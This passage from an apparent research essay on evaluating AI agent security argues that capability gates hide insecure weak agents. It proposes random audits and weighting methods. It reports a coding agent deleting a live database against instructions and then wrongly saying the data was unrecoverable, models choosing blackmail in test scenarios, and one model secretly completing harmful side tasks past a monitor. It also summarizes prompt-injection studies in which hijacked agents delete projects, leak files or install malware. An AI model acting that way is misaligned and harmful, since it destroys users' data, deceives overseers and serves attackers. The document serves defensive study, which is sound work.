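The best evidence that weakness protects people comes from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which tested web agents when they were still clumsy. The agents worked on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site for software projects. The user asked the agent to do something easy, such as comment on a post. The attacker could only write posts, comments and issues, as any user could, and planted instructions in them to do something harmful, such as delete a project or change an account's email address. Each agent faced 84 attacks.

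An AI judge decided whether each attack had diverted the agent from the user's request, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been completed. OpenAI's o1 was diverted in 85.7% of attacks but completed the attacker's goal in only 16.7%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a system prompt that warned it about such instructions, was diverted in 50% of attacks and completed the goal in 3.6%.

Evtimov and colleagues then labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand to see where the attacks failed. In nearly half of the attacks, the agent started following the attacker. Sometimes it went back to the user's task. Often, though, it kept reasoning toward the attacker's goal but got confused and clicked on unrelated things, which they called "security through incompetence".

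A capability gate would have worked fairly well on these agents. o1 scored highest on ordinary tasks on the two sites, at 21%, and was also the most dangerous when hijacked. The other models with a score on those tasks completed at most 6% of attacks. But the model that reached 6%, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had completed only 2% of the ordinary tasks. Some of the attacker's goals were evidently easier than the tasks in the capability test.

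### Why the protection shrinks

Suppose an attack diverts an agent with probability d and then takes n steps, and the agent gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent,

P(harm) = d × p^n

Once the agent is diverted, only p^n matters.

| Chance of getting each step right | One-step attack succeeds | Ten-step attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
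| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 99% makes the ten-step attack more than eight times as likely to succeed. It makes little difference to the one-step attack, because agents already complete a single step 80% of the time. The only way to offset the increased risk is to lower d by making agents harder to divert.

Results on newer agents fit this picture. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, tested agents that operate a whole computer, and later added newer models. They gave each agent the same 50 attacks and inspected by hand how each one ended. Four of the agents were:

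| Agent | Attack succeeded | Couldn't reach the attack or finish it | Ignored the attack | Recognized the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25 of 50 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Attacks on Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 succeeded equally often, 50% of the time, but failed for different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 mostly got lost or failed partway through the attack, while Opus 4.6 noticed that it was under attack. Opus 4.5, which came between them, was competent enough to finish the attacks and rarely noticed them, so attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time.

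These rates are high partly because Liao and colleagues picked the 50 attacks that had worked best in an earlier round. In that round, they placed each agent directly on the page with the hidden instructions, and all 50 attacks worked on Sonnet 3.7. Half of them failed when Sonnet 3.7 had to find the page itself. A user who gave that agent a direct link would have removed much of its protection.

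By late 2026, weak capability offered little protection on some tasks. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) examined whether attacks on web applications still work when they pass through Claude Code, Codex or Grok Build. Depending on the agent, 38 to 40 of the 44 harmful consequences still occurred. The small differences between agents came from failures to carry out the request, not from refusals, and similar failures also disrupted legitimate tasks.

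*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models on controlling a robot arm, mostly in simulation, in 36 tasks where a safe agent would have refused or warned the user. No model refused or gave a warning in any task. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. In the remaining runs it attempted the task and failed, so only its lack of skill prevented an unsafe outcome, and higher reasoning effort removed most of that protection.

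The increase was largest when the user asked for something harmful, such as drawing a banned symbol. Unsafe outcomes on these requests rose from 50% to 100%. For prompt injections, the rate was 91% at both settings. Some of those attacks only required the agent to change a number in a configuration file, which it could already do without thinking hard. These rates are rough because there were only about a dozen injection tasks and even fewer harmful requests.

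### Harms that take one easy step

GPT-4o is a good example of an agent that a capability gate would turn away. In preliminary tests, Liao and colleagues found that it often couldn't even find the page with the attack on it. Once they put it there, this is how often it tried to carry out the attack and how often it succeeded at least once in three runs:

| Where the attack was | Leak a file: tried | Leak a file: succeeded | Damage or alter data: tried | Damage or alter data: succeeded |
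|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | 73% | 0% | 94% | 91% |
| Forum | 88% | 0% | 95% | 90% |
| Chat | 100% | 30% | 98% | 95% |

Leaking a file takes several steps, such as finding it, copying its contents and posting them somewhere the attacker can see, while deleting a system folder can take a single command. GPT-4o was willing to attempt both, but its limited capability prevented most of the leaks and hardly any of the deletions.

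The leak results also show why it matters which ability a gate measures. GPT-4o never managed to leak a file through the forum or the shared documents, but it succeeded in 30% of the chat cases, where sending something is easier. An evaluator who tested it only on the forum would have concluded that it couldn't leak files.

In shopping, weak agents seem to be easier to steer than strong ones, so they may not be safer in this respect. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop whose incentives conflicted with the customer's, and measured how often the agents bought the best option for the customer. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never did, while GPT-5.5 did 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. Sol reached 90% at high effort. These scores also depend on ordinary skill at choosing products, but even the better models did worse than on the same choices without steering.

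Liao and colleagues excluded the strongest open agent they could obtain because it struggled with basic tasks such as opening files. That was reasonable for a study of the agents people are most likely to use, but it means their results can't show whether an even weaker agent would follow an instruction to delete something.

### What a gate would have hidden in INFUSE

A study that attacks both weak and strong models can show what a gate would have left out. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs and organizing files. They hid instructions in material that the agent would read while working. Their 56 attacks included stealing login keys, adding administrator accounts and installing malicious software. The study included 26,220 attacked runs without added defenses.

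Each run received two scores. For the first, an AI judge read the transcript and decided whether the hidden instruction had influenced the agent's actions. For the second, automatic checks looked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or an altered password file. The first score measures whether the agent was fooled, and the second comes closer to measuring whether the attacker gained anything.

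Eighteen of the models also did the same jobs without an attack. Suppose a gate requires a model to complete at least half of those jobs, according to the judge. Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 3 Flash Preview would fail. Averaging the published rates, with equal weight for each model, gives:

| | Models | Judged compromise | Verified harmful traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the gate | 4 | 22.2% | 13.4% |
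| Passed the gate | 14 | 18.9% | 16.4% |

The weak models were fooled slightly more often but left slightly fewer harmful traces. We would expect this if they followed the attacker's instructions but sometimes failed to carry them out. Their incompetence provided some protection, but far too little to call them safe. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of its jobs, yet the checks found harmful traces in 16.2% of its attacked runs.

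The gate would have removed about 5,500 attacked runs, including about 700 with harmful traces. The actual average rate of harmful traces across all 18 models was 15.7%. Assuming that the four failing models were harmless would have given an estimate of 12.8%, while assuming that they resembled the models that passed would have given 16.4%. Treating the weak models as harmless would therefore have produced the larger error.

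The differences between the two groups are no larger than about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced them. Among the 14 models that passed the gate, the rate of judged compromise ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, so passing is almost no help in predicting how often attackers fool a model. The gate used only 40 jobs, and Llama 3.1 8B, which completed 18, would have passed with two more.

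Several individual results are also doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of judged compromise, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the low rate came from runs cut short by a cost limit and isn't evidence of robustness. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku before it could be tested without an attack. It completed only 25% of jobs under attack, so it would probably have failed that test. Gemini 3 Flash Preview has only 94 attacked runs, and it completed far fewer jobs than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests something may have gone wrong in its runs.

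Changing these choices one at a time gives the following averages, with the models that failed first and those that passed second.

| Choice | Judged compromise | Verified harmful traces |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 22.2% and 18.9% | 13.4% and 16.4% |
| Leave out Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% and 20.1% | 13.4% and 16.8% |
| Count Claude 3 Haiku as failing | 21.5% and 18.9% | 12.7% and 16.4% |
| Leave out Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.9% and 18.9% | 12.5% and 16.4% |
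| Use automatic tests of the jobs for the gate, so only 5 models pass | 20.1% and 18.5% | 14.0% and 20.3% |

The order stays the same every time, which is mildly reassuring. But these are the same few models rearranged, so the table isn't five separate pieces of evidence.

Both scores also contain errors. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge missed 24 of 60 runs in which the agent had followed the attacker. The sample was chosen to include many hard cases, so the overall miss rate may be lower. The automatic checks sometimes count harmless actions that resemble the attack. Capable agents may trigger more of these false alarms, which would inflate their rate of harmful traces. GPT-5.4, for example, had harmful traces in 19.6% of runs, but the judge found compromise in only 12.6%.

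The software around the model, called the scaffold, also mattered a great deal. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 22% worked again. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, since they repeated only attacks that had already succeeded once. Still, the rates above describe these models in one simple scaffold, and an airline using another might see very different rates.

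High ability didn't make a model safe either. GPT-5 completed the user's job in 94% of attacked runs, and the judge found it compromised in 26%. It often treated the hidden instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out along with the user's request, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Two public attack competitions

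Benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers adapt. Two large competitions tested whether capable models are better at resisting persistent attackers.

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, for prizes worth $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 made a model break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

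*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, limited to instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. For most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

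This competition is more useful than WASP for finding out whether weak models are easier to steer, because a model couldn't look secure merely by failing to reach the hidden instruction. The organizers wrote the start of each conversation in advance, so the agent had already reached the instruction, and the harmful action was close to what it was already doing.

Attack success was weakly correlated (−0.31) with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with more capable models attacked successfully a little less often. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, which is consistent with a strong protective effect, no effect or a modest effect in the other direction. Nearly all the models were also fairly capable, and a narrow range of ability can hide a relationship.

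The pattern looks clearer within some model families. Attack success was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier. Models from one developer probably share much of their safety training, so comparing them removes some of the differences between companies. But these are only five models from two families, and Nguyen and colleagues found no consistent pattern within OpenAI's models, where judged compromise was 8% for GPT-5 Nano, 26% for GPT-5 and 13% for GPT-5.4.

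Who trained a model seems to affect its resistance to attacks more than how capable it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Participants didn't spend equal effort on every model, so small differences mean little. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran the same 2,679 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL, the attacks worked 2.5% of the time against Claude and 53% against Qwen.

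### Harm from mistakes

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, and it deleted his live database anyway. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable.

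A low capability score would not have protected Lemkin's database. The agent needed only access and one bad command to damage it, and an agent that makes more mistakes is more likely to issue that command. In practice, weak agents may cause less of this damage because people don't trust them with live databases, but then the data is safe because access is restricted.

More capable agents do seem to cope better when things go wrong, though the link is again weak. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compared agents' scores in normal conditions, C, with their scores when something disrupted the task, P. It measured the loss as

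relative loss = 100 × (C − P) / C

An agent that drops from 80% to 60% loses 25% of its score, while one that drops from 20% to 12% loses 40%. Without dividing by C, the weaker agent would look more robust only because its score started lower. As a share of C, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the losses of DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash differed by a factor of more than ten on one benchmark, even though the two models were only one point apart on a general capability index.

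Greater ability doesn't help if the agent fails to notice that a request is dangerous. Sun and Zhang included innocent requests that were unsafe in the scene, such as wiping a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue. GPT-6 Astra caused the harm in 71% of these cases at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. With more effort, it got better at carrying out the task but not at recognizing the danger. A high capability score therefore suggests that an agent will make fewer clumsy mistakes, but not that it will avoid carrying out harmful requests.

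### Can injection results speak for other safety properties?

Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, and it doesn't generalize well to other safety properties. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and later extended two of the tests to about 40 models. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table compares their results with those for prompt injection, with signs flipped where needed so that a positive number means more capable models were safer.

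| Safety property | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting injections, in the 2026 competition | 13 | +0.31 |
| Resisting injections, as judged in INFUSE | 16 | +0.28 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21, later 41 | +0.08, later +0.34 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | 21, later 40 | −0.44, later −0.16 |

The last row covers tests in which the models could choose to blackmail someone or leak information. The more capable models in the original group did so more often, but this relation was much weaker in the larger group and may not be real. Even so, an evaluator who used the injection results to predict this behaviour could easily get the direction wrong. Once Wang, Han and colleagues controlled for capability, the models that resisted injections best were not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks or avoiding blackmail.

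Capability was a much better predictor of how well the models did ordinary customer-service tasks, with a correlation of +0.60. This gives some support to using one capability test as a rough guide to another ability. But the correlation is far from perfect, so a model that scores poorly on one task may still do well on another.

Safety tests disagree partly because they score failed attempts differently. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that a user asks for directly, counts a failed attempt as safe, and Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on it. On InjecAgent, which tests resistance to prompt injections and mostly doesn't count failed attempts as safe, the same model was second worst, resisting only 32% of attacks.

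Even that 32% covers only the 116 of 300 cases in which Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid response, because InjecAgent excludes invalid responses from the score. Across all 300 cases, the model would have resisted 12% of attacks if every invalid response had been a successful attack, and 74% if none had. OpenAI's o3-mini gave valid responses in all 300 cases and resisted 87% of attacks. Invalid responses were more common among weaker models, so gating on valid responses leaves the most uncertainty about the systems whose safety is in dispute.

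How well a model resists one kind of deception doesn't predict very well how it handles another either. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) compared false information, which can lead an agent to wrong conclusions, with traps that send it down useless paths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false information best of five newer models. It was misled 26% of the time but still entered 58% of the traps. Qwen 3.5 was misled 47% of the time and entered 99% of the traps.

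### What a weak score is worth

Suppose an agent completes 30% of an airline's bookings, and an attacker can always fool it into trying to sell a ticket for $1. In ten independent attempts, the attacker has about a 97% chance of getting at least one ticket. The score is relevant, but it is far too high to show that the system is safe. Arguing that a system is safe because it is incapable requires a score close to zero after serious efforts to elicit its best performance, and the argument holds only until the system improves.

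To assess the risk of stolen card numbers, the airline should test whether the agent can search files and send messages with the tools it will actually have. The booking score is at best a rough indicator of those abilities.

A weak capability score is almost no evidence that a system won't cause a harm that takes only one command. The evidence on prompt injection suggests that weak models are about as easy to steer as strong ones, or somewhat easier, and that their clumsiness protects people mostly by making long attacks fail. An agent that reads messages from strangers and can delete anything important needs a security test whether or not it passed the capability gate.

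The 30% score is a reason for the airline to keep the agent away from live bookings. An agent that fails 70% of the time puts customers at risk through its own mistakes, even if nobody attacks it.

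## How can testing cover the systems that fail the gate?

Evaluators can give the later tests to a random sample of the systems that fail the gate. They can use this audit sample to estimate how all the failing systems would do on those tests, even if nobody understands why weak systems are secure or insecure.

### Auditing 15 of the 60

Of the 100 systems in the running example, 40 passed the capability gate, and 8 of those 40 were insecure. Suppose the evaluators now draw 15 of the 60 failing systems by lot, run the full security test on them and find 6 insecure. Each of the 15 stands for 60/15 = 4 failing systems, so the estimate for all 100 is

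8 + 6 × 4 = 32 insecure systems

Before the audit, the results allowed anything from 8 to 68. The standard error of the new estimate is

60 × √[(1 − 15/60) × 0.4 × 0.6 / 14] ≈ 6.8

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 45. This formula relies on the bell curve, which is a rough guide for a sample of 15. An exact calculation gives 20 to 46. The interval is wide, but the evaluators can now see that the 20% failure rate among the tested systems was probably too low for the whole group. They also learn that the gated evaluation caught only about a quarter of the insecure systems, which verification bias had hidden.

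The general method is inverse-probability weighting. Let Y be 1 if a system is insecure and 0 if it is secure, let π be its chance of getting the security test, and let N be the number of systems. Then

estimated insecure share = (1/N) × sum over the tested systems of Y/π

Every system that passed the gate was tested, so each insecure one counts once. Systems that failed had a 25% chance of being tested, so each one found to be insecure counts four times. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes this weighting as standard in quality monitoring when inspections are selective but their probabilities are known.

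The failing agents don't all need the same chance of being tested. Suppose 10 of the 60 can reach customers' payment details. The evaluators might test all 10, with a weight of 1, and a random 10 of the other 50, with a weight of 5. If they find 5 insecure agents in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimate is 8 + (5 × 1) + (3 × 5) = 28.

Every system needs a known, non-zero chance of being tested, which rules out strict gates and picking systems on a hunch. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, because one insecure system with a 2% chance of being tested would count as 50 systems if selected. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) reduces this instability by dividing by the total weight of the cases actually drawn, which introduces a slight bias.

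Evaluators also shouldn't replace a system in the sample because its developer refuses the test. If 3 of the 15 developers refuse and 6 of the other 12 systems are insecure, the estimated number of insecure systems among those that failed the gate is 24 if all three untested systems are secure and 36 if none is. Publishing both figures is better than assuming that the untested systems resemble the tested ones.

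### What a clean audit proves

Suppose instead that all 15 audited systems are secure. If 18% of systems like these were insecure, an audit of 15 would still find none about 5% of the time, since 0.82^15 ≈ 0.05. A clean audit therefore can't rule out a rate of about 18% at the 95% confidence level. Among these particular 60 systems, as many as 9 could be insecure at the same confidence level.

That would still be useful to someone who can accept 20 in 100, because it would put the total at no more than 17. But to rule out as few as three insecure systems among the 60, the evaluators would need 38 clean tests.

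Evaluators should choose the sample size before they start, because otherwise they may keep testing until they get the result they want. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits of agent runs and checked the estimate after every run, up to 3,000 runs. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

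Since many agents may share a model, evaluators can also learn more by sampling underlying models first and then agents within each model.

### Getting more from a small audit

Running a quick automated test on every system can make the audit more precise. Suppose an attack script flags 18 of the 60 failing systems. Among the 15 audited systems, the script flagged 4, all of them insecure, and missed 2 other insecure systems. The script seems to miss 2 insecure systems in every 15, or 8 in 60, so the estimate is 18 + 8 = 26 insecure systems among those that failed. Adding the 8 insecure systems that passed the gate gives 34 in 100. The margin of error falls from about 13 systems to about 9, because the audit is needed only to estimate the script's mistakes.

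If m is the cheap test's prediction for a system and T is 1 when the system gets the full test, the formula is

estimated insecure share = (1/N) × sum over all systems of [m + (T/π) × (Y − m)]

Random selection keeps this estimate unbiased even if the cheap test predicts poorly, as long as the audited systems' own results weren't used to make its predictions. Poor predictions only make the estimate less precise.

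Ameur and colleagues used this approach by having an AI judge grade every run and people check a random sample. On a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, it kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points. When they corrected for the judge's average error rates without auditing each agent, the bias was as high as 24.5 points, and none of 250 attempts ranked all four agents correctly. The judge's accuracy depended on the kind of run, which varied between agents. Similarly, an attack script could work well on strong agents but miss most of the faults in weak ones.

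Elaborate sampling plans don't seem to help much. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, auditing every run with the same probability gave a variance only about 8% higher than that of the best possible plan. In a deliberately difficult case with about 100 audits, *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the truth 93.9% of the time with uniform sampling, but only 88.9% when auditors concentrated on records like those with past errors. For a first audit of 15 systems, drawing lots is probably good enough.

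### Does anyone audit below a gate?

No AI developer or evaluator appears to publish a random audit of the systems that failed its capability gate, though some do test weaker models.

Anthropic (2026) reports extensive safety tests for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that it says is not at the frontier. On one prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% of the time against the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The rate for the previous small model, Haiku 4.5, was 83.2%, a weakness that a company testing only its best models would have missed.

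In another safety test, Haiku 5.5 secretly completed a harmful side task 6% of the time when an automated monitor couldn't read its reasoning, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku often refused to attempt the side task, and when it did attempt it, the monitor usually noticed.

Anthropic still applied a gate to chemical and biological weapons tests. Because Haiku 5.5 wasn't at the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it and left out the studies that use human experts and participants. For weak models, METR's template for developers behind the frontier also relies on tests that take few resources.

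Government testers also evaluate models other than the leaders. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones. But CAISI chose those models deliberately, so its result can't be weighted to represent the models it didn't test.

### When an audit isn't possible

If a buyer has only a published table, or a developer has withdrawn the systems that failed, sensitivity analysis can show how insecure the untested systems would have to be to change the decision.

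If q is the insecure share among the 60 untested systems, the overall share is 0.08 + 0.6q. Suppose a regulator can accept 20% overall. Then

0.08 + 0.6q = 0.20, so q = 0.20

The decision changes if more than 20% of the untested systems, or 12 of the 60, are insecure. The answer depends heavily on what the regulator can accept:

| Acceptable insecure share overall | Untested systems that can be insecure |
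|---|---|
| 10% | 2 of 60 |
| 20% | 12 of 60 |
| 30% | 22 of 60 |
| 50% | 42 of 60 |

The next step is to judge whether the untested systems are likely to be above or below that point. In the INFUSE results described earlier, attacks on models below a capability gate left harmful traces 0.82 times as often as attacks on models above it, but the judge found compromise 1.17 times as often. Applying those ratios to the 20% rate among the tested systems gives an overall share of about 18% or 22%. Whether the systems meet a regulator's 20% limit therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures the regulator uses, but they would meet a 50% limit on either measure.

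The range of assumptions has to come from outside the results, such as a study of similar systems. When nobody can justify a range, Ameur and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of answers and not ranking the systems. They also show how extrapolation can fail. Their human-labelled data didn't cover a fifth of one agent's runs, so its success rate could have been anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. Extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is below that range, while the true rate was 52.5%.

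### Putting security first

Testing security before capability also avoids missing security results. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, November 2026) proposes such a protocol for organizations such as banks. A platform must first pass gates that include resistance to prompt injection, correct permissions and complete records of its actions. Only platforms that pass every gate enter the capability ranking, so a high capability score can't make up for poor security.

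Their detailed procedure runs both ordinary tasks and attacks on every platform before applying the gates. Every platform therefore gets a security result, but the evaluators have to pay for attacks on platforms that may turn out to be useless.

The protocol is still a proposal. In Ali and colleagues' trial at a global bank, a panel scored ten platforms on capability alone, based on vendors' demonstrations and without any attacks. The scores on nine supposedly different abilities were so similar that the researchers suspect the panel was partly judging the quality of the demonstrations. If a capability gate used such scores, which platforms got a security test could depend on how polished the vendors' presentations were.

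Putting security first can also reward a system for doing nothing, because an agent that ignores every request resists every attack. Ali and colleagues include a minimum reliability requirement among their gates, which such an agent would fail. Evaluators should also check that the agent was able to take the harmful action.

A cheaper option is to run a few quick security tests beside the capability gate. The draft benchmark described earlier has 55 security metrics, so the costs of different designs in the 100-system example would be:

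| Design | Security results to produce | What it shows about the 60 failing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gate only | 2,200 | Nothing |
| Five quick tests on all 60 as well | 2,500 | Whether any of them has an obvious fault |
| All 55 tests on a random 15 as well | 3,025 | An estimate for all 60, with a wide margin |
| Pass mark lowered from 60% to 40% | 3,300 | Full results for 20 of them, nothing for 40 |
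| All tests on every system | 5,500 | Full results for all 60 |

The figures for the lower pass mark are based on the even spread of scores assumed earlier. Lowering the pass mark costs more than the audit and still leaves 40 systems with no results. The quick tests are the best value for finding obvious faults, but only the audit shows how many faults they miss.

### Counting partial attacks

Counting only completed attacks gives weak agents credit for failing halfway. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, avoided this when they tested agents on 142 phone tasks with malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other content. They separated five outcomes. Here are the results for four of the six agents:

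| Agent | Attack completed | Partly carried out | Resisted, user's task done | Resisted, user's task failed | Never reached the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 11 | 39 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 17 | 53 | 10 | 22 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | 39 | 8 | 54 | 5 | 36 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 29 | 7 | 42 | 11 | 53 |

Chen and colleagues count partial attacks as successes and leave out runs that never reached the attack. By this measure, attackers succeed 47.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44.3% against GUI-Owl. If only completed attacks count, Claude looks safer, at 33% compared with 37% for GUI-Owl.

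MAI-UI has the lowest attack success rate, at 40.4%, but that excludes the 53 of 142 tasks in which it never reached the attack. If it had resisted the attack in all 53, its rate over all 142 tasks would be 25%. If it had followed the attacker every time, the rate would be 63%, slightly above Gemini's best case of 61%. MAI-UI is probably safer than Gemini here, but the published results don't quite prove it.

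Separating these outcomes takes more work than checking whether the harm occurred. Chen and colleagues used an AI judge to label ambiguous runs, and people who checked 76 of its labels agreed with 92.1% of them.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) counts an attack as successful at an even earlier point, when the agent clicks through to the attacker's website. This makes it easier to compare how readily agents follow the attacker, but it overstates how often customers would lose money or data.

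### Helping a weak system reach the decision

Evaluators can also do the difficult part of a task for the agent and see what it does next. *InjecAgent* (2024) used a simple version of this by assuming that the agent had already called the right tool and received a response containing the attack.

Liao and colleagues placed agents directly on the page with the hidden instructions. Attacks on Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, succeeded 46% of the time when it started on that page and 10% when it had to find the page itself. In a version that simulated an inattentive user approving everything, the rates were 94% and 42%.

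Evaluators should report both the rate with help, which better measures how the agent responds to an attack, and the rate without help, which is closer to what would happen in use.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, went further and tested single decisions, using 700 risky moments from real phone use. In one, a user asks for a song and the app shows a page selling a subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant has done nothing useful. In their main results, for 684 of the moments:

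| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM was harmless 90.5% of the time, almost as often as Claude, but it chose the safe action in only 19% of cases. When Tang and colleagues took away the screenshots from several models on 200 cases, the models looked safer because they couldn't see what they were doing. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%.

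Even at the point of decision, AutoGLM usually did nothing useful, so testers might need to give it more help to learn how it would behave. Building the tests is also slow. Tang and colleagues had to find realistic moments and define a safe and an unsafe action for each, and some reasonable actions may have matched neither.

### Lowering the gate

If evaluators want to keep a capability gate, they can set it below the level that worries them. The agent from earlier, with a true success rate of 55%, fails a 20-task gate 25% of the time if it needs 10 successes. Lowering the pass mark to 8 reduces that to 6%. But agents with a true rate of 45% then pass 75% of the time instead of 41%, so the evaluators run more security tests.

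Lowering the gate works well for unlucky scores and modest elicitation errors, but it doesn't help with harms that take only one easy step.

### When is a test worth its cost?

A strict gate makes sense when failing it keeps a system out of use. If an airline rejects a booking agent and deletes it, testing the agent's security would prevent no harm to the airline. A gate also makes sense when the later test's result would be undefined.

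Otherwise, testing a failed system pays if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the test finds a serious fault, L is the loss averted by finding it, and c is the cost of the test. L should allow for the chance that nobody exploits the fault. It is zero if the company would deploy the system unchanged whatever the result.

Suppose the airline wants to use a failed booking agent to sort customers' email. A security test costs $5,000, and finding a serious fault would avert an average loss of $200,000. The test pays if the chance of finding such a fault is above

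$5,000 / $200,000 = 2.5%

If 2 of the 15 audited agents had faults this serious, the best estimate of p is 13%. At that rate, the test saves about $27,000 on average, so the airline should run it. But 2 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 40%, so the average saving could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $81,000.

Without an audit, p is even harder to estimate, because an evaluator could use existing studies to defend very different values for weak agents. *AgentCanary* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between agents' usefulness and their security, which suggests that agents that fail a capability test are more likely to have security faults. Across eight models, Tang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between ordinary ability and the share of relevant actions that were safe. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), the most capable model scored 51.3 out of 100 for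 safety, behind two others at 59.5 and 58.6, though the safety set had only 12 cases.

The uncertainty matters most when the break-even chance is in the plausible range. If the agent handles only public timetables and could lose at most $2,000, a $5,000 test can't pay for itself. If the potential loss is $10 million, the break-even chance is 0.05%, and showing that p is lower than that would take about 6,000 clean tests. A small audit therefore can't justify skipping the test. Evaluators would need a strong argument that the system can't cause the harm, or they could remove its access to whatever it might damage.

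The rule also undervalues the first few tests, because an audit of 15 systems provides evidence about the other 45. An evaluator who decides one system at a time may judge every test not quite worth running, and so never learn that the assumed p was wrong.

The same trade-off applies to deciding when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind of failure. It builds on an old method for estimating the chance that the next animal seen belongs to a new species. That method divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. By the same calculation, if four kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 200 runs, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 2%.

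Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on that chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once the limit is low enough. The test tasks need to resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. Someone also has to decide what limit is low enough, given that a rare new failure could do far more harm than all the common ones.

### A results table that shows the gaps

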